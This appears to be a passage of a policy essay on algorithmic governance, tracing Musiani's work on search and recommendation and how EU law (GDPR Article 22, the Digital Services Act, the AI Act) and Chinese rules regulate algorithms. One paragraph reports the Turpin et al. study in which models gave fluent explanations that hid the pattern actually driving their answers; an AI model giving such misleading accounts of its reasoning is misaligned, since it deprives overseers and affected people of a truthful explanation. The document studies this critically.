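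### Whether algorithms have agency

Musiani asked what autonomy algorithms have, "if any", but left the question open. Wright (2021) answers it in *Governance by Algorithms (Research Summary)*, a summary of her essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit organisation. He imagines a shopper who finds a recommendation offensive. He doubts that the person who supplied the data or the designer can answer for a decision they took no part in, and wonders whether the algorithm should then count as an agent. He concludes that it cannot, because it is unable to realise what it is doing.

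Wright's conclusion is sound if agency means moral responsibility. But Musiani comes from science and technology studies (STS), where agency often means only the capacity to make a difference, so even a speed bump can have it. The weaker part of Wright's argument is the premise that designers took no part. Amazon's engineers chose the similarity measure and decided which purchases to count. They built the procedure that selected the offensive book for that shopper, even though they did not pick it themselves, and a company can be responsible for such a procedure.

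Wright is more interesting on the promise of objectivity, one of Gillespie's six dimensions. He suggests that people who complain about a result risk being told that they are the biased ones, since the machine is supposed to be neutral, and that institutions then reorganize their work around the algorithm and question it less. He offers no evidence that this happens with search or shopping, but he at least explains how a ranking could acquire authority, which Musiani's essay did not.

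Just and Latzer fall between the two positions. They call agency "imposed" when a simple and controllable program acts as an extension of its owner's wishes, and "delegated" when the program acts within a range of options, as a member of parliament acts for voters. They think most algorithmic selection is now delegated. The comparison with parliament helps explain the scope of delegated agency, but it is misleading about accountability, because voters can question a member of parliament and elect someone else, while users have no such power over a ranking.

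AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have made the question more practical. Tech Policy Press' *Governing AI Agents with Democratic Algorithmic Institutions* argues that such agents increasingly work as institutions and actors at the same time. Just and Latzer gave algorithms both roles in 2016, when the idea of algorithms as actors was mostly theoretical. An agent that buys goods or sends messages for its user fits the description of an actor much better than a list of books does. Gahnberg's proposal also suits such agents, since it would look for the relevant rules by examining an artificial agent's properties, whatever the application.

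### What Musiani changed in 2021

In the Italian chapter, Musiani resolves the ambiguity of the word "by". She now describes algorithms as a means of regulation and power for the people who develop them and put them to use. She repeats the essay's closing question about a world ruled by algorithms, but adds that this means rule by those who develop, produce and maintain them. She also explains "governance", which the essay left undefined, using the word to indicate that public institutions make rules together with software developers, industry and civil society.

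Musiani changed her original cases least. She still lists clicks and recommendations among PageRank's criteria, and still calls Amazon's algorithm both secret and patented. She wrote in the essay that recommendations influence book purchases every day, and in the chapter that they influence thousands of purchases a day, both times without a source. More significantly, she cut Gillespie's six dimensions, "double automation", and Benkler's account of users and search engines ordering the web together. She kept Google's role as gatekeeper, so cutting Benkler's account removes the essay's conflict over who holds power in search.

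The first new case is content moderation on social media. Musiani explains that most systems aren't fully automatic. Software selects posts that may break the rules, and human moderators examine them. At the time, Facebook had about 15,000 moderators and YouTube about 10,000. How some systems work is secret even when their purpose is public. For example, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft shared a database of terrorist images, videos and texts that nobody outside the companies could inspect. YouTube's Content ID, which blocks copyrighted material or lets the owner earn money from it, also blocked many legitimate videos, and critics said YouTube didn't clearly explain how to appeal.

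The second is predictive policing, where software estimates the risk of crime and directs officers to places or people. Musiani describes PredPol, an American program based on a model from seismology. Such models predict aftershocks much better than first earthquakes, and PredPol likewise estimated the chance that crime would soon recur where it had already happened. She objects that the program pushes the historical and social causes of crime into the background, and that its results would indicate a need for more surveillance in a place where residents might instead need more protection.

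She also asks whether such software reinforces discrimination. It could do so through the police records it uses. Suppose two streets each have 10 burglaries a month, but police patrol the first more heavily and record 6 there and 3 on the second. A program that uses only these records will rate the first street as twice as risky. If the police then patrol it even more, they may record 8 burglaries there the next month, widening the gap in the records even though the streets are equally dangerous.

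These are stronger examples of governance than a list of books. The police intend to control behaviour and have legal authority to do so, and residents of a heavily patrolled street cannot easily opt out. Musiani notes that most predictive policing systems still only advise officers, who make the final decision, and she calls for attention to whether officers can really overrule the software. Her caution seems right, because the specialists in the Anthropic experiment were also free to overrule their AI agent and seldom did.

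Musiani reports that current research rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology drives society from outside, and studies the economic, cultural and political conditions in which people design algorithms. She attributes the view of algorithms as independent external forces to the media and public debate. She agrees with the researchers, concluding from the four cases that algorithmic governance depends on its context, sometimes serving companies and sometimes giving way to regulation or public protest. She quotes Yeung's definition to clarify what governance means, but does not mention that it is narrower than the one she wrote with Epstein and Katzenbach five years earlier.

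Musiani's treatment of secrecy changed most. The essay mentioned industrial secrets only briefly. In the chapter, she argues that some transparency seems necessary for people to understand and contest the rules inside a system. But she also cites recent studies, including one by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, which found that complete transparency is often neither possible nor desirable and would not cure unfairness or manipulation. The police argue that criminals would exploit a system they understood, a version of the financial industry's argument about credit scores. Musiani replies that secrecy also makes it very hard to assess the system's effects on society.

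She sees more promise in a side effect of automation. Programming a rule requires writing it down, which can expose a norm that officials used to apply without stating it. Disputes over scores for unemployment risk, creditworthiness and university admission brought such norms into the open. She argues that audits could do the same, because publishing a system's code may oblige its owners to explain the assumptions behind it.

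The weak point is the stress on code. Just and Latzer had warned that disclosing source code might often be insufficient, since even programmers increasingly do not know what their selection systems will produce. Musiani takes the word "audit" from company accounts, which outside firms examine before a company announces its results. Those auditors see the books without publishing them, so the comparison better supports giving inspectors confidential access to data and results. With PredPol, the crime records, more than the formula, would show whether the software was sending officers back to the streets they already watched.

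## How the law took up the essay's questions, 2016 to 2026

Musiani closed her essay with questions about regulating algorithms, and lawmakers in the European Union have since had to answer them. Nothing suggests that they took the questions from her, and one of the answers is older than the essay, since a 1995 directive already restricted decisions that software makes about people on its own.

### Automated decisions and credit scores

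The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, keeps that restriction in Article 22. The article generally forbids decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person have one of its staff intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

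Neither of Musiani's own cases fits this easily. A list of books rarely has significant effects on the shopper who sees it. A low search rank can ruin a small business, but ranking a web page is not obviously a decision about a person. Credit scoring fits much better, but the word "solely" left a gap, because the agency that calculates a score could say that the bank decides, and the bank could say that a clerk looked at the file.

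In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved an applicant whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The ruling narrowed a gap in the law that would have left her unable to get an explanation from anyone, since the lender doesn't know how the score was produced and the agency could say it had made no decision.

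In this ruling, the court merged the two steps of Musiani's double automation by treating the analysis itself as the decision if a lender nearly always acts on it. It is still unclear how much a lender must rely on the analysis to count as relying on it "strongly". The specialists in the Anthropic experiment were in charge throughout but usually followed their AI agent, and a lender that followed scores as often might well fall under Article 22.

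In February 2025 the court ruled on a customer's right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the assessment, which was made by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. This is similar to the confidential inspection that accountants carry out, a comparison Musiani used in 2021.

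Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would recast the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The member states agreed on their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White explained in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come. The 2016 wording therefore remained in force.

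### Rules for rankings and recommendations

An EU regulation of 2019, which has applied since July 2020, deals with both of Musiani's cases. A search engine must publish the main parameters that determine its rankings, and the relative importance of each. An online marketplace must give its sellers the same information in its terms and conditions. Both must explain whether payment can improve a position. Lawmakers accepted the concern about gaming that Hardt had raised in New York, and did not require companies to disclose the algorithm itself or details that would let people manipulate results to consumers' harm. The Digital Omnibus would repeal the regulation because later laws partly overlap with it.

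The most important of these is the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Article 27 requires online platforms, including shops, to state in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems. A platform that offers several ways of ordering a list must let users switch between them where the list appears. The Act does not count search engines as online platforms, so the 2019 duty still matters for them.

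*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) summarises the heavier duties of services that reach 45 million people in the EU each month, about 10% of its population. Under Article 34, these services must assess the "systemic risks" of their design and algorithms, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' health. They must then reduce those risks. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data. Article 40 requires them to explain their algorithms to regulators and give data to approved researchers.

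Opting out of profiling gives users less freedom than it may seem to. Amazon's personal suggestions depend on a shopper's history, so Article 38 obliges the company to offer an alternative. But the list of what other buyers of a product bought, which Sharma and colleagues studied, was the same for every visitor and would probably still appear after a shopper opted out. PageRank also gives each page the same score for everyone, so a user who refuses profiling still gets Google's judgement of which pages matter, without the personal adjustments.

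Amazon nevertheless fought the duty. In 2023, while challenging its designation as a very large platform, it asked the EU's General Court to suspend Article 38, on profiling, and Article 39, which requires a public archive of advertisements. The court suspended only the archive requirement, and the Court of Justice later reversed that suspension. Amazon has since lost the main case and appealed, as Peers records, and the Commission has also filed an appeal.

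Article 40 does more to address the problem raised by Musiani's cases, because it covers data as well as criteria. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the research organisation AlgorithmWatch is using the article to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. Agarwal and Sen needed a browser extension and a thousand volunteers to study those clicks. An author whose book never appears beside a bestseller gains less from Article 40, because the right to data belongs to researchers who study risks to society, not to people who object to their own ranking.

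### Enforcement under the Digital Services Act

The Commission can fine a very large service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first fine, of €120 million, to X in December 2025 for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. In 2026 it fined the online shop Temu €200 million and later backed the company's plan to fix the problems, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). In July it fined AliExpress, another online shop, €550 million for failing to control sales of unsafe or illegal products, according to Chávarri's *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress* (2026).

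Recommendation became the main target on 6 November 2026, when the European Commission objected to how TikTok's "For You" feed shows users more of whatever they have interacted with, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls this a "rabbit hole" that can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. Officials told Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, that this was EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. That may overstate the novelty, since MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) had reported in July that the Commission objected to personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook, along with infinite scrolling and autoplay.

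TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the investigators concluded that it had not analysed them properly or set adequate safeguards. The risk assessments required by Article 34 therefore put a company's knowledge of a danger on record. The finding against Meta over scam advertisements, on 3 December, followed the same pattern. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Both findings are provisional, and the companies can still contest them.

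The TikTok case also does not depend on showing that feeds harm the average user. Stray and colleagues found no detectable effect on well-being when they changed people's feeds, but they measured average effects among desktop users of other platforms. A feed could still be dangerous for a small group while leaving most people unharmed. The DSA requires companies to assess that kind of risk, though the Commission will still have to show that TikTok poses it.

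On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. Its developer, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. But many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and it is unsettled whether the duties apply to those too. Article 34 of the Act covers a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one.

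### The AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 addresses Musiani's question about "specific contexts" by listing them. It bans a few practices, such as using only profiling or personality traits to predict that an individual will commit a crime. The ban does not cover PredPol's predictions, which are about places. The Act also imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and some police work. Ordinary web search and book recommendations are not on the high-risk list. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out, and the DSA remains the main law for them.

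For high-risk systems, companies must manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to override it and must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Musiani had seen the same danger in predictive policing.

Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties by 16 months for most high-risk uses, to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for others, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system still took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, describes the changes as support for companies that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more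 cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU has only delayed the problem. People who worry about too little oversight could also object to the delay, because it gives lenders and employers more than a year without the new duties.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, a date the amendments did not change (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

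### China's rules on recommendation

China regulated recommendation algorithms earlier and in some respects more strictly. Under rules in force since March 2022, services must let users turn off personalised recommendations or delete the labels they have assigned to those users. Companies may not use what they know about customers to charge them unreasonably different prices. Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which published a first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022.

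The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values" and to show approved kinds of content prominently, for example on home pages and in lists of trending searches. The state therefore regulates algorithms partly to steer the public with them. Musiani treated governance of algorithms and governance by algorithms as two sides of one relationship, and in China a single rule can do both. The DSA gives the Commission no comparable power to choose which opinions appear first, but its provisions on "civic discourse" give companies a reason to consider what officials might regard as harmful.

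### Secrecy and technical opacity

Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity: trade secrecy, the public's lack of technical skill, and the way machine learning works at scale. Trade secrecy hides information that someone already has. If a lender awards 30 points for a steady job and takes away 20 for a missed payment, publishing the points lets anyone recalculate a score. A large language model contains billions of numbers that training adjusted automatically and no engineer wrote as rules. Some companies let anyone download all of these numbers, yet researchers still struggle to explain why such a model gave a particular answer.

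Musiani's essay does not account for this third kind. The remedy in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling partly addresses it, because one can change an applicant's income, run the system again and compare the results without knowing how the system works. This method works best when a system uses a short list of facts, but a language model may respond to any word in a long document and can answer the same question differently the second time.

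Asking the model for its reasons can also mislead. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then favoured "A" on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why a fluent explanation from a model is not enough to satisfy a right to an explanation.

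The AI Act relies heavily on testing for the most powerful models. Testing works better than disclosure for technically opaque models because testers can observe how a model behaves without fully understanding how it works. But they can miss any behaviour they don't think to provoke.

### Responsibility for AI agents

AI agents make Musiani's questions about autonomy and responsibility harder to answer. The Amazon shopper in her essay chose from a list, but someone today can tell an agent to buy a present for under €30, and the agent may pick the shop, the book and the delivery date. In that case, neither the user nor any engineer chose the book. Rules that help people understand a ranking or switch off profiling are also less useful when software reads the page for them.

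EU law has mostly kept responsibility with people and companies. The AI Act divides duties between a system's providers and its professional users, and a business that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, as Mills notes. A new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not at fault, and a court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money wasted on an unwanted book, for which the buyer must rely on contract and consumer law.

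The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a similar view of responsibility. In a note to his Tanner Lecture, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he writes that relations between a person and a bot can so far be reduced to relations with the people who design or deploy it, though generative AI may change this. The reduction still seems workable in law, since a company can owe compensation for an act that none of its staff foresaw, just as a dog owner can. It is less satisfying as an account of blame, because careful designers might have been unable to predict the act.

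### Whether regulation makes the power legitimate

A company could obey all of these laws and still lack a right to its power. Lazar calls the network of social relations that software mediates "the Algorithmic City". Unlike a telephone line, the software monitors these relations and changes them as they happen. He doesn't want to abolish this power and thinks companies or others can exercise it properly if they pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so.

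The DSA addresses the first two of Lazar's conditions. Its rules on risk limit the ends a feed may serve, and its disclosure and audit requirements improve the procedure. It does not resolve the third, authority, because TikTok's unelected managers still decide what the feed should maximise, even if the company can be fined when they decide badly. By Lazar's conditions, regulating these companies does not by itself make their power over users legitimate.

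Defenders of regulation can answer that democratic law supplies the missing authority. An elected parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the DSA, which leaves ranking to companies within limits that lawmakers can tighten. Similarly, most people accept that a bank's unelected managers may refuse a loan, because the law permits it and sets conditions. This answer works only if the law is democratic. In China, the law also regulates feeds, but users have no real vote on the values that a feed must promote.

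Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, accept that authority comes from law but doubt that current laws provide it. They criticise the legal scholar Anu Bradford for treating companies' worldwide adoption of EU rules as approval of Europe's values. They point out that Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and complies because refusing would be expensive. They think power is legitimate only if the governed authorise it through their own institutions and keep a right to refuse it. This objection is strong for a user in Brazil whose feed changes because of a rule made in Brussels, but weaker for users in the EU, whose representatives voted on the rule.

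The democratic answer is most convincing for what lawmakers decided, such as the option without profiling. They never decided how much a link should count or what a feed should maximise. Companies have only permission to make those choices, which is a weaker justification than a mandate. Newspaper editors also have only permission, but a dissatisfied reader can buy another paper, while a business that depends on Google has no such easy alternative. The EU addresses this dependence in a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, which forbids "gatekeepers" such as Google and Amazon from favouring their own products in rankings. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could one day be named a gatekeeper too.
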